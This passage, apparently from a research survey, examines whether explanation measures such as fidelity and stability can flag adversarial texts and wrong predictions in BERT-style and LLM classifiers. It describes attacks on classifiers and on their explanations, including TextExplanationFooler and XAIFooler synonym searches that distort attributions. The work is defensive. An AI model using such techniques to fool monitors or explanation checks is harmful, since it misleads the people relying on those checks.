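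An experiment on sound recordings is less encouraging. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021) used adversarial perturbations in a known segment of each recording to establish which segment mattered for the prediction. The surrogate's fidelity was only slightly higher when the explanation picked that segment than when it picked another, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. If fidelity can't separate right explanations from wrong ones, it is a poor basis for judging the predictions they explain.

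Low fidelity could still signal error if wrong predictions depended more often than right ones on something an attribution cannot capture, such as a combination of many words. The difference in fidelity between wrong and right predictions would have to hold among texts of similar length, because removing five words matters more in a short review than in a long article. It would also have to hold within each predicted class and at the same level of confidence. Otherwise, fidelity might add no information beyond the confidence score.

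### Fidelity on benign and adversarial texts

The most direct comparison found the opposite of what a low-fidelity alarm needs. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, a paper they later retitled *Robust Infidelity*, measured the fidelity of Integrated Gradients on four datasets. They replaced words with an "unknown" token in order of attribution until the predicted label changed. If the label of text *i* changes after $C_i$ of its $N_i$ tokens, the fidelity over *n* texts is

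$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{C_i}{N_i}.$$

A five-token review whose label changes after two tokens scores 0.6. A text whose label never changes gets the lowest score, 0. The table gives average fidelity, multiplied by 100, for benign texts and for successful attacks. HotFlip is a character-level attack that uses the model's gradients.

| Classifier and dataset | Benign | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | GeneticAttack | HotFlip |
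|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 49.1 | 69.0 | 87.9 | 79.8 | 77.1 |
| BERT, Wikipedia comments | 30.4 | 70.3 | 74.1 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| BERT, Civil Comments | 10.3 | 18.8 | 34.1 | 31.8 | 47.3 |
| BERT, climate tweets | 67.8 | 81.8 | 80.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 45.5 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 56.7 | 57.6 |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia comments | 11.8 | 42.3 | 53.3 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| RoBERTa, Civil Comments | 5.0 | 13.5 | 19.2 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
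| RoBERTa, climate tweets | 72.2 | 55.2 | 73.1 | 51.9 | 47.9 |

Fidelity was higher under attack in 29 of the 32 comparisons. According to Crothers and colleagues, this is because attacks are designed to change the label with few edits, so the new label depends heavily on a few altered words. Integrated Gradients ranks those words highly, and masking them soon restores the original label. The three exceptions all involve RoBERTa on climate tweets, where benign texts already had the highest fidelity. The researchers suggest that the attacks there damaged the few words the classifier relied on, which spread the attribution over the rest.

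These results support the first premise of the argument, that manipulation changes explanation measures. They also show that manipulation usually raises fidelity, which a detector that flags low fidelity would miss. A detector could flag high fidelity instead, but the published averages aren't enough to work out how many benign texts it would also flag.

The comparison also doesn't separate fidelity from confidence. Attacks that stop as soon as the label changes can leave a text just past the decision boundary. Masking almost any word that supports the new label would then reverse the change, and a benign text near the boundary would get a high score for the same reason. Crothers and colleagues did not compare texts at equal confidence, so their comparison does not test the second premise, that the change persists among high-confidence predictions. They also did not match the texts by class,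 which matters for the two sets of comments.

About 91% of the benign Wikipedia comments were not toxic. Removing words from an inoffensive comment should rarely make it toxic, so a good classifier should keep the same label and get a low fidelity score. RoBERTa's label never changed for 86% of the Wikipedia comments, compared with 9% for BERT, although the two were about equally accurate. Low fidelity here may reflect resistance to manipulation.

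Masking a word can change a prediction, as an attack does. One news text began "Venezuela prepares for Chavez recall vote", and BERT correctly classified it as world news. Replacing "vote" with "election" changed the label to business news, and so did masking "vote". The explanation for the original text therefore had high fidelity, which revealed a weakness in a prediction that was still correct.

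A fidelity threshold would also need to be reset for each classifier. Scores on benign texts ranged from 5.0 to 72.2 across the eight classifier-dataset pairs. When Crothers and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on adversarial versions of Civil Comments, its fidelity on benign comments rose from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9, depending on the attack used for training. Adversarial retraining hardly changed its scores on benign climate tweets.

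### Saturation

Comprehensiveness has a further weakness at high confidence. With two classes, the log-odds of the predicted class equal its lead in logits, and the probability *p* changes with the log-odds *ℓ* at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{d\ell} = p(1-p).$$

This rate is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99, so losing the same amount of evidence changes the probability much more near 0.5 than near 0.99. In Delaunay's example of two redundant cues, removing one lowers the log-odds by 1.7, from 4.5 to 2.8. The table shows the effect of the same loss from other starting probabilities.

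| Log-odds before and after | Probability before and after | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 → −0.85 | 0.701 → 0.299 | 0.401 |
| 2.8 → 1.1 | 0.943 → 0.750 | 0.192 |
| 4.5 → 2.8 | 0.989 → 0.943 | 0.046 |
| 6.2 → 4.5 | 0.998 → 0.989 | 0.009 |

An attribution that correctly identifies the strongest cue gets a low comprehensiveness score when the prediction is very confident and other cues remain. If a service flagged every text with a score below 0.1, it would flag the redundant-cue example at 0.046 but not a less confident prediction that lost the same amount of evidence. Scores are compressed most for confident predictions, which are the ones that most need a detector.

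The compression affects some confident errors less than others. Removing "awufl" from the misspelt review reverses the prediction, so the log-odds fall across the steep part of the curve and the probability drops by 0.87. Among confident predictions, comprehensiveness mostly separates those that depend on one or two words from those with plenty of support. Predictions on many adversarial texts depend on one or two words, but so does the prediction on a benign review whose only opinion word is "awful". A paraphrase with small style cues spread over many words falls in the same group as most well-supported correct predictions.

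Calibration changes the score too. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 turns 4.5 and 2.8 into 2.25 and 1.4, and the fall in probability grows from 0.046 to 0.102. The classifier gives the same labels and relies on the same words, but its measured fidelity more than doubles. Conversely, the film-review classifier that Raina and colleagues made overconfident by lowering the temperature would tend to have very low comprehensiveness whenever enough evidence remained to support its label.

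### Attribution on the log-odds scale

One remedy is to measure the fall in log-odds instead of probability. The redundant-cue example then scores 1.7 wherever it starts on the curve. With two classes, changing the temperature multiplies every text's score by the same factor, so the same texts still score lowest. However, log-odds have no upper limit, and small changes in probability near 0 or 1 become very large changes in log-odds, so Delaunay clips all probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 before converting them.

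One can also compute the attribution itself from log-odds. Delaunay's version applies KernelSHAP to

$$v(S) = \ln\frac{\tilde p(S)}{1 - \tilde p(S)},$$

where $\tilde p(S)$ is the clipped probability of the predicted class when the classifier sees only the words in *S*. This option already exists in the standard SHAP software and needs no extra queries. On the stroke note, it ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" first, with scores of about 1 each.

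It brought no consistent benefit on natural text as a whole. Delaunay compared the methods on 60 sentence pairs and 40 emergency notes. The table gives comprehensiveness, measured in probabilities, for Tev1-0.8B, one of the small decision models.

| Task | Random order | Leave-one-out | KernelSHAP, probabilities | KernelSHAP, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three options | 0.195 | 0.591 | 0.658 | 0.664 |
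| Sentence pairs, yes or no | 0.156 | 0.466 | 0.563 | 0.497 |
| Emergency notes, three options | 0.056 | 0.433 | 0.453 | 0.446 |
| Emergency notes, yes or no | 0.052 | 0.382 | 0.422 | 0.445 |

The log-odds version of KernelSHAP did clearly worse on the yes-or-no questions about sentence pairs. Many of those predictions were not saturated, and the probability fell close to 0 when the text was empty. Clipping turns such a value into a log-odds of about −9, which strongly affects the fitted scores. Across six decision models, ordinary KernelSHAP led by 0.001 to 0.014 when Delaunay measured comprehensiveness in probabilities. The log-odds version led by about 1% when he measured it in log-odds. Neither difference was statistically significant.

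We rarely know which words in real text a model should have relied on, so Delaunay also planted rules. One rule might be to classify any note containing the code word "velvet" or "cobalt" as urgent enough for immediate care. When either of two words was enough to trigger the rule, leave-one-out found them with a precision of 0.64 and LIME with 0.74, while both versions of KernelSHAP reached at least 0.98. Averaging over many combinations of words therefore solved most of the problem without log-odds.

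Log-odds helped more in distinguishing redundant pairs of words from pairs that work only together. With *v* for the model's output, the test for words *a* and *b* is

$$I_{ab} = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

A negative result means the words are redundant, and a positive one means they reinforce each other. In the running example, with "The film was" as the background, the result is 0.98 − 0.95 − 0.90 + 0.50 = −0.37, so "severely" and "awful" are redundant. Once Delaunay knew which two words to test, four queries gave the right sign in 98% to 100% of his cases.

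Finding the pair and its sign together was harder. A fuller version of the test, run on the five highest-ranked words, succeeded for 97.5% of two-word redundant rules on the log-odds scale and 87.7% on the probability scale. For rules that required both words, it succeeded every time on the probability scale and 91.1% of the time on the log-odds scale. The better scale therefore depends on how the words combine, which is unknown in advance, though the four-query test can help.

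Delaunay did not test whether any of these scores differ between right and wrong predictions or between benign and adversarial texts. Log-odds remove a distortion from fidelity, but that does not necessarily make it better at flagging errors. Computing time is another obstacle for a service that wants to check every text. A full explanation from 512 word combinations took 13 to 54 seconds on the five faster models, compared with 23 to 141 milliseconds for a single prediction.

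### Texts unlike anything in training

*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) points out that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and leave-one-out all rest on the erasure hypothesis, which assumes that the effect of removing a word shows how important it was. But removing words often leaves text that no one would write. If the classifier's training data contained nothing similar, a change in the output may reflect the strange input as well as the missing word.

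Crothers and colleagues use a positive phrase from a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", to illustrate the problem. Integrated Gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest, and deleting them in that order gave these results.

| Remaining text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The beautiful images and solemn words | 99.1% |
| The images and solemn words | 98.6% |
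| The and solemn words | 96.4% |
| The and words | 88.0% |
| and words | 94.2% |
| words | 94.6% |

The attribution highlighted sensible words, but the label never changed, so the explanation received the worst possible fidelity score. The classifier was also more confident about the single word "words" than about "The and words". Feng and colleagues had found that older networks were similarly confident on nearly empty inputs.

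Crothers and colleagues compared the classifiers' internal representations of masked and unmasked texts to see how unusual the masked inputs are. In film reviews, which averaged 12 tokens, masking two important tokens moved the representation far from those of ordinary reviews. Wikipedia comments averaged 97 tokens, and their representations moved less with each masked token. But on average, about 70% of a comment's tokens had to be masked before BERT's label changed or no tokens were left to mask. The label change that determines the fidelity score therefore often occurs on text that is mostly placeholders. The comparison shows that the classifier represents masked texts differently, but not how much of any particular change in probability results from this difference.

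The method of removing words changes the fidelity scores even when the attribution stays the same. Delaunay kept the log-odds KernelSHAP rankings for the three-option sentence pairs but replaced the top words with a placeholder unfamiliar to the model instead of deleting them. Comprehensiveness fell from 0.664 to 0.598, and sufficiency worsened from 0.287 to 0.402.

Unnatural masked text is a less serious problem for detection than for explanation. Detection can work without establishing exactly why a word matters, as long as masking affects adversarial and benign texts differently, which it may do even if every masked text is strange. But the strangeness adds variation unrelated to any attack, and this variation differs between classifiers and between short and long texts. It also makes it harder to conclude from a low-fidelity explanation that the classifier handled the original text unusually,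 since the low fidelity may come from the masked texts instead.

### Fluent replacements

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to replace words instead of leaving gaps. The method chooses which words to keep unchanged, and the language model replaces the rest. It produces 20 versions of each text, half meant to preserve the predicted label and half meant to push the classifier towards a different one. For the running example, a version of the second kind might be "The film was severely underrated". LIME-LLM then fits a weighted linear model to the classifier's outputs, as LIME does.

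The researchers tested it with BERT classifiers on 150 texts, 50 each from sets of film reviews, hateful or offensive posts, and ungrammatical sentences. They compared each method's word scores with the words people had highlighted as reasons for the label. The figures below are the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a method ranks a highlighted word above an unhighlighted one.

| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
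|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LLiMe, an earlier method, lets a language model paraphrase the whole text freely. This changes many words at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the prediction.

These results measure agreement with human highlights, which is plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues call it explanation fidelity. A faithful explanation would score poorly if the classifier relied on irrelevant words. LIME-LLM may also have an advantage, because a language model asked to change a review's label will tend to replace the words that a person would consider important, so the model's own judgment of the text can influence the scores.

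Broken text does not fully explain LIME's low scores. Random noise should give an AUC of about 0.5, but LIME scored 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.745, higher than any method in the table. This suggests a systematic cause, such as scores that point towards the wrong class, and makes LIME-LLM's lead over LIME hard to interpret. LIME-LLM's gain over Integrated Gradients, between 0.016 and 0.058, is more informative. On a second measure, which gives more weight to precision among the top-ranked words, Integrated Gradients did better than LIME-LLM on film reviews and slightly better on hateful or offensive posts.

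The main limitation for detecting errors is that the researchers tested only texts the classifier had labelled correctly, so they have not shown how the method's scores differ for wrong predictions or adversarial texts. Fluent replacement may also behave differently on attacked text. If LIME-LLM replaces "awufl" with an ordinary word, the prediction could change because the misspelling is gone or because of the new word. If it keeps "awufl", the sentence is still unlike most training text, however fluent the other words are.

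The results also depend on the language model that fills the gaps. The AUC on film reviews was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced the main results, but 0.578 with GPT-4.1. Some language models may refuse to rewrite the texts that a moderation service most needs to check. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hateful or offensive posts, which Mihaila and colleagues attribute to safety filters.

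## Explanation stability and what instability shows

Stability compares the explanation for a text with the explanation for a slightly altered version that has the same meaning, whereas fidelity compares an explanation with the classifier's behaviour on one text. Neither measure requires the correct label, so a service could alter each incoming text a few times, explain every version, and treat large differences between the explanations as a warning.

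### Measuring stability

Measuring stability takes a way to change the text and a way to compare the explanations. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) uses tiny amounts of random noise, which suits numerical inputs such as pixels. Nobody can add 0.01 to a word, so in a text classifier the noise has to go into the embeddings. Most studies of text swap words for synonyms, paraphrase or add typos instead. One can also leave the text alone and run the explanation method again, which shows how much the scores vary because the method samples at random. (The word "stability" has another use too. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is stable if the prediction stays the same when a few more words join the highlighted ones.)

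The simplest way to compare explanations is the flip rate, the share of texts whose highest-scoring word changes. Other measures also compare lower-scoring words. The following made-up results are for a longer negative review and two altered versions of it.

| Text | Five highest-scoring words, in order |
|---|---|
| Original | awful, severely, plot, dull, acting |
| First version | awful, plot, film, acting, cast |
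| Second version | cast, film, acting, plot, awful |

The Jaccard overlap divides the number of words two lists share by the number of different words they contain. Each altered version shares three words with the original, and the two lists together contain seven different words, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43, in both cases. But a rank correlation on the shared words is 1 for the first version, which keeps them in order, and −1 for the second, which reverses them. The rank correlation ignores the words that dropped out.

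Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes account of both. It averages the overlap at every depth of the list and gives more weight to the top. With $L_{1:d}$ and $M_{1:d}$ for the first *d* words of two lists of length *k*, and a setting *w* between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-w)\sum_{d=1}^{k} w^{d-1}\,\frac{|L_{1:d}\cap M_{1:d}|}{d} + w^{k}\,\frac{|L_{1:k}\cap M_{1:k}|}{k}.$$

At *w* = 0.5, the first version scores 0.78 and the second 0.05. A higher *w* spreads the weight further down the list.

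Cosine similarity compares the scores themselves, so it can miss a change in how the words rank. If two words score 0.08 and 0.07 before an edit and 0.07 and 0.08 after it, the cosine similarity is 0.99, although the top word has changed. Measures based on the size of the change can overstate stability when scores are small. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) describes a test that inserts the same word into five similar texts and records how much its score varies. One explanation method, ABELE, looked stable partly because its scores were small. Leave-one-out scores also shrink at high confidence, so these measures can make explanations of confident predictions look more stable than they are.

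Some measures therefore divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, the model's internal representation or its logits (*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, 2026). Dividing by the change in logits helps distinguish an explanation that changed along with the prediction from one that changed while the prediction stayed the same.

### From an unstable explanation to a wrong prediction

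The argument for treating instability as a warning is that a harmless change to a text shouldn't change which words matter to the classifier. If it does, the prediction may depend on something accidental, such as the exact synonym an attacker picked. Replacing that synonym with another could make the classifier rely on the same words as before the attack.

This is most plausible for attacked texts near the decision boundary, where a small edit can restore the original label. With two classes, a word's leave-one-out score for one label is the negative of its score for the other, so changing the label reverses the ranking. But a service can detect a label change without computing any attributions, so measuring stability is useful only if it also gives a warning when the label stays the same and confidence stays high.

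A confident error may have an unusually stable explanation. In the misspelt review, "awufl" has by far the highest score, and changing "film" to "movie" would probably leave it ranked first. In the original review, the scores of "awful" and "severely" are small and close together, so a much smaller disturbance could change their order. A detector that flags instability might flag the original review and pass the attacked one.

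*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a related pattern on five datasets, most of which do not contain text. Different classifiers tended to agree on the explanation when one feature had a large weight, and disagreed more when no feature dominated, even though they reached the same decisions. The paper compares classifiers rather than versions of a text, but its results fit the idea that concentrated evidence makes explanations more stable. Crothers and colleagues found that attacks often concentrate the evidence on a few altered words.

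A direct test would compare the stability of explanations for attacked and benign texts at equal confidence. Tuck and Verma's detector, GPS, compares the two kinds of text, but it measures the stability of embeddings, not explanations. There is more evidence on benign texts alone, which matters because the instability of their explanations determines how many false alarms a detector raises.

### Instability on benign texts

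The largest set of measurements comes from *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, which covers two kinds of transformer. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which use the words on both sides of each token. Qwen and Llama are decoders, which read from left to right and normally generate text. The researchers prompted the decoders to classify each text and read off the probability of each label. For every combination of six models and three datasets, they altered each of 200 texts in 18 ways, which makes 64,800 cases. They ranked the words by leave-one-out. The table gives flip rates in percent, with the number of parameters in brackets.

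| Model | SST-2 reviews | AG's News | IMDB reviews | Average | Average, same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110 million) | 41.3 | 42.2 | 59.0 | 47.5 | 47.1 |
| RoBERTa (125 million) | 28.2 | 50.4 | 60.7 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Qwen (7 billion) | 14.8 | 12.7 | 16.8 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Llama (8 billion) | 14.9 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen (14 billion) | 14.6 | 5.1 | 15.9 | 11.9 | 10.5 |
| Llama (70 billion) | 10.2 | 3.1 | 11.5 | 8.3 | 7.5 |

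The last column includes only cases in which the altered text kept its label, so changes of label do not explain the instability.

Deleting words changed the encoders' top word in 83% of cases and shuffling nearby words changed it in 69%, but replacing words with synonyms or translating the text into German and back changed it in only about 3%. If all six kinds of change counted equally, these averages imply a rate of roughly 60% for swapping or deleting characters. A detector that tests stability with typos would therefore flag most benign texts on BERT.

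The gap between encoders and decoders is hard to interpret, partly because of two details of the method. The published formula identifies the top word by its position, so deleting an earlier word could count as a flip even if the same word stayed on top. The method also breaks ties in favour of the leftmost word. If a decoder is so certain that no single deletion changes its recorded probability, the first word is always its top word, and the explanation looks perfectly stable. Size may also matter more than architecture, since the decoders are at least 56 times as large as the encoders. Among the decoders, the flip rate fell as size increased.

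Another oddity in the encoder figures is that the rate at which RoBERTa kept its label rounds to 1.000, even though some of the altered texts had lost a fifth of their characters. Delaunay's decision models did change some of their labels under random typos. The encoder results therefore need confirmation from a second study.

Whatever causes these differences, a service cannot reuse one model's threshold for another. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 texts are adversarial. If the service flagged every text whose top word changed after one such alteration, it would flag about 4,700 benign texts with BERT and about 820 with the largest Llama model. Even if it caught every attack, 98% of its alarms would be false with BERT and 89% with Llama. The threshold would also need to differ between kinds of text, since RoBERTa's flip rate was twice as high on long film reviews as on short ones.

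The contrast is smaller when comparing the top five words instead of only the top one. The average Jaccard overlap of the top five was 0.60 to 0.62 for the encoders and 0.85 to 0.89 for the decoders. The encoder averages lie between the overlap from sharing three of the five words (0.43) and sharing four (0.67).

With one altered version per text, a check that used only synonyms would have a much lower false-alarm rate, flagging about 3% of benign texts on the encoders. If the check used ten versions and flagged a text whenever any of them changed the top word, the rate would rise to about 26%, assuming the versions behaved independently. Nobody has shown how many adversarial texts such a check would catch.

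Sakib and colleagues also used synonyms, but they compared explanations of different reviews with the same label rather than two versions of one review. They averaged the cosine similarity of the SHAP scores over all such pairs. For BERT on SST-2 test reviews, the average was 0.110 before they swapped in synonyms and 0.095 afterwards. Low values are expected because the measure compares scores by word position, and words at the same position in two different reviews have little to do with each other. On the same unaltered reviews, the average was 0.200 for RoBERTa and 0.006 for DistilBERT, so the choice of model affected it far more than the synonyms did.

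BERT's decline was statistically significant (*p* = 0.021), but that does not make it useful for judging individual texts. If the test compared two groups of 200 reviews with roughly normal scores, the reported *t* value of 2.32 corresponds to an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. This AUC measures only how well the scores separate reviews with words replaced by synonyms from untouched ones. Sakib and colleagues say their measure detects misaligned predictions, but they give no detection rate and do not compare right predictions with wrong ones.

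### Variation between runs on the same text

LIME and KernelSHAP choose subsets of words at random, so they can explain the same prediction differently each time. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) kept the text and classifier fixed and varied the number of shortened texts LIME samples from 1,000 to 7,000. Average similarity to the explanation at the default of 5,000 was only 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms, 82% for short posts from a gender-bias dataset and 71.5% for IMDB film reviews. Longer texts generally need more samples because the linear model has more words to fit. Part of the instability a detector measures is LIME's sampling noise unless the detector allows for this variation.

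Much of the instability under altered texts may still come from the classifier. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, kept the text fixed and perturbed only the output probabilities. Explanations barely changed for LIME and for two methods based on Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. This is consistent with the LIME result, because noise in the outputs is different from a change in the samples. The finding is mildly encouraging for detection, since instability from the classifier could carry information about the prediction, while sampling noise cannot.

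The most detailed evidence on confidence comes from tabular data, not text. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times with the same trained model. For tabular data, SHAP fills in an absent feature with values from other rows, and each run used a different sample of 100 rows. With a neural network trained on 45,000 credit records, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first about 96% to 97% of the time.

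The researchers then compared confident predictions (probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of the uncertain predictions were usually less stable, but rankings for confident predictions sometimes varied as much as rankings partly scrambled at random. On the credit data, several kinds of model had less stable explanations for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the scores in explanations of confident predictions can be small and close together, so minor fluctuations change their order.

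The 42.9% figure does not apply to text. Text explanations usually delete or mask words, so they need no sample of other rows, although KernelSHAP still samples subsets of words. Saturation probably causes instability in text too, because it also compresses the word scores of a confident prediction. A detector that looks for changes in how words rank by score could then raise many false alarms on confident benign texts.

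Reducing the variation can also make the explanation worse. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random rows with a compressed summary of the data, the explanations varied much less between runs, but on the credit data they were further than before from the explanations produced with the full data. Low variation can therefore mean that a method repeats the same distortion.

### Average and worst-case stability

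Average stability measures how much an explanation changes after a random edit to the text, while worst-case stability measures how much it changes after the most damaging edit a search can find. A detector that alters each text a few times measures something close to average stability.

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) approached the worst case with an attack called TextExplanationFooler. The attack ranks words by how much the attribution changes when each is hidden, then works through them in that order. For each word, it tries up to 15 synonyms and keeps the one that changes the attribution most without changing the label. Across five datasets, it disrupted attributions more than random synonyms did.

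In a news story about a military base in Romania, replacing a few words reduced the correlation between the old and new word scores to −0.07. The classifier's confidence in the correct topic fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. One replacement turned "Rumsfeld" into "Clinton", which changes the facts of the story but not its topic. Some of the measured instability may therefore come from real changes in meaning.

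TransformerExplanationAttack, a successor to TextExplanationFooler, takes its replacement words from a language model so that they fit the sentence better. In the film review "press the delete key", it changed "press" to "hit". The correlation fell to −0.05, while confidence in the negative label fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. TextExplanationFooler had changed "press" to "newspaper", which ruined the sentence and still left a correlation of 0.6.

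In the paper that introduced the newer attack, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022), the worst case for a text *x* is

$$k(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{D\big(A(x'), A(x)\big)}{d(x', x)},$$

where *x′* ranges over nearby texts with the same predicted label, *D* is the distance between the two attributions and *d* is the distance between the texts. Dividing by *d* gives a natural replacement such as "hit" a higher value than a clumsy one that changes the attribution equally. No search can check every nearby text, so any measured value of *k* is only a lower bound.

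XAIFooler, which Burger and colleagues designed to attack LIME, keeps the most important words and replaces up to a tenth of the words in a text, or three in a short one. In one description of symptoms, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking, while the predicted diagnosis remained peptic ulcers.

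A large shift in an explanation can come from how LIME handles repeated words. In a tweet that already contained "thinking", XAIFooler changed "think" to "thinking", and "thinking" rose from fifth to first in LIME's ranking. LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, so the edit merged two words into one feature.

The next table shows why a baseline matters. It gives the share of top words that stayed in the top group for BERT classifiers. That group had five words for film reviews, three for symptoms and two for the short posts.

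| Texts | LIME repeated on the same text | Random synonyms | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Symptom descriptions | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Short posts | 87% | 75% | 71% |

When LIME was rerun on unchanged film reviews, 17% of the top words dropped out, and random synonyms raised this loss by only three percentage points. A detector that combined LIME with random synonyms would therefore mostly measure LIME's own variation on these reviews. The search found more instability while keeping the label the same. Since the classifiers scored roughly 90% to 97% on ordinary test texts, most of these predictions were presumably correct. A small edit that overturns an explanation is therefore poor evidence of an error, and an attacker could use such edits to provoke false alarms.

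### How the measure and the search change the result

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, but an attack on an explanation has no equally clear criterion for success. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) counted an attack as successful if it reduced the similarity of two LIME explanations to a chosen threshold. They then ran XAIFooler's search with several similarity measures. The table gives success rates at a threshold of 50% on batches of 50 symptom descriptions, with DistilBERT as the classifier. For the last column, the researchers rescored the successful attacks, giving partial credit when a word in one explanation had a synonym in the other.

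| Similarity measure | Success rate | With credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall distance | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard overlap | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, *w* = 0.5 | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, *w* = 0.7 | 20% | 12% |
| RBO, *w* = 0.9 | 8% | 0% |

LIME's explanations looked unstable for nearly every text or for fewer than one in ten, depending on the measure. The Kendall result comes from an unusual formula that counts the positions where two lists have different words. One new word at the top pushes all the others down and can make every position differ. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved, so it is also sensitive to such shifts.

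The Jaccard result mostly reflects the word replacements themselves. If an edit changes "dull" to "boring" and the new word takes the old one's place in the top five, the two lists share four of six distinct words, an overlap of 0.67, even though the explanation means the same thing. Giving credit for synonyms corrects this, so nearly all the apparent instability disappears. Without the same correction, a detector that swaps words for synonyms would count its own edits as instability.

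Hwang and colleagues found an equally sharp contrast in their credit data. Almost no pairs of runs differed by more than a randomized baseline when compared by the distance between scores, but 10% to 65% did when compared by their top three features, depending on the model and sampling method.

The choice of search method also affects whether an explanation appears stable. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) compared XAIFooler's greedy search, which fixes one replacement at a time, with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates whole sets of replacements. On symptom descriptions, with RBO at *w* = 0.5 and a strict threshold of 30% similarity, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 45% of texts and the greedy search on 9%. The test used only about 20 texts per dataset, and the greedy search did better in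 some other settings. Still, an explanation that stays stable under one search may change under another, so it can safely be called stable only with respect to the search used.

A successful search can also be misleading. In a description of a rash on someone's "back, elbows, and knees", the greedy search changed "knees" to "hips". The edit passed the automatic checks on meaning and pushed the explanation past the threshold, but it changed the location of the rash. The genetic algorithm reached the same threshold by changing "covered" to "encompassed", which is awkward but doesn't change the symptoms.

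## Detectors built on attribution and word masking

Fidelity and stability each reduce an explanation to a single number, which an attack can raise or lower. Most published detectors avoid having to decide which change signals an attack by passing a text's word scores to a second, smaller classifier, which learns from examples how the scores of adversarial texts differ from those of benign ones.

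To build such a detector, a developer attacks the main classifier and keeps the altered texts that fool it. The developer then computes word scores for these texts and for a similar number of benign ones, and trains the detector to tell the two groups apart. The detector therefore depends on the attacks used in training, so its results on other attacks matter as much as those on familiar ones.

Researchers usually report accuracy or the F1 score on a test set in which half the texts are adversarial. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged texts that really are adversarial, with recall *R*, the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags:

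$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On a balanced test set, flagging every text gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. A detector that flags half the adversarial texts and no benign ones is far more useful but has the same F1, so F1 alone is not enough to compare detectors. Attacks make up a much smaller share of the texts most real services receive than of these test sets, so the detectors' precision would be lower in use.

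### Hiding one word at a time

The most direct score comes from hiding a word and checking whether the label survives. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) introduced word-level differential reaction (WDR), which replaces one word at a time with an "unknown" token and measures how far the originally predicted class still leads in the logits. With *y\** for the class predicted from the full text and $f(x \setminus x_i)_y$ for the logit of class *y* without word *i*,

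$$\mathrm{WDR}(x_i) = f(x \setminus x_i)_{y^*} - \max_{y \neq y^*} f(x \setminus x_i)_y.$$

A negative score means that hiding the word changes the label. Attackers try to replace as few words as possible, so the new label should depend heavily on the replacements, and hiding one of them should often restore the original label. The label of a benign text more often stays the same, even when its most important word is hidden.

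In the running example, hiding "awful" leaves "negative" ahead by 2.2 and hiding "severely" leaves it ahead by 2.9, so both words have positive scores. The classifier labels the misspelt version "positive", but hiding "awufl" puts "negative" ahead by 2.2, so the misspelling has a score of −2.2. The detector takes the scores of all the words in the text as input and learns which patterns indicate an attack.

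WDR measures leave-one-out effects in logits, so it isn't compressed when probabilities flatten near 1. It also exploits the high fidelity that Crothers and colleagues found in attacked texts. It can mistakenly flag a benign text whose label depends on a single word, because hiding that word can also produce a negative score.

### Learning from SHAP values

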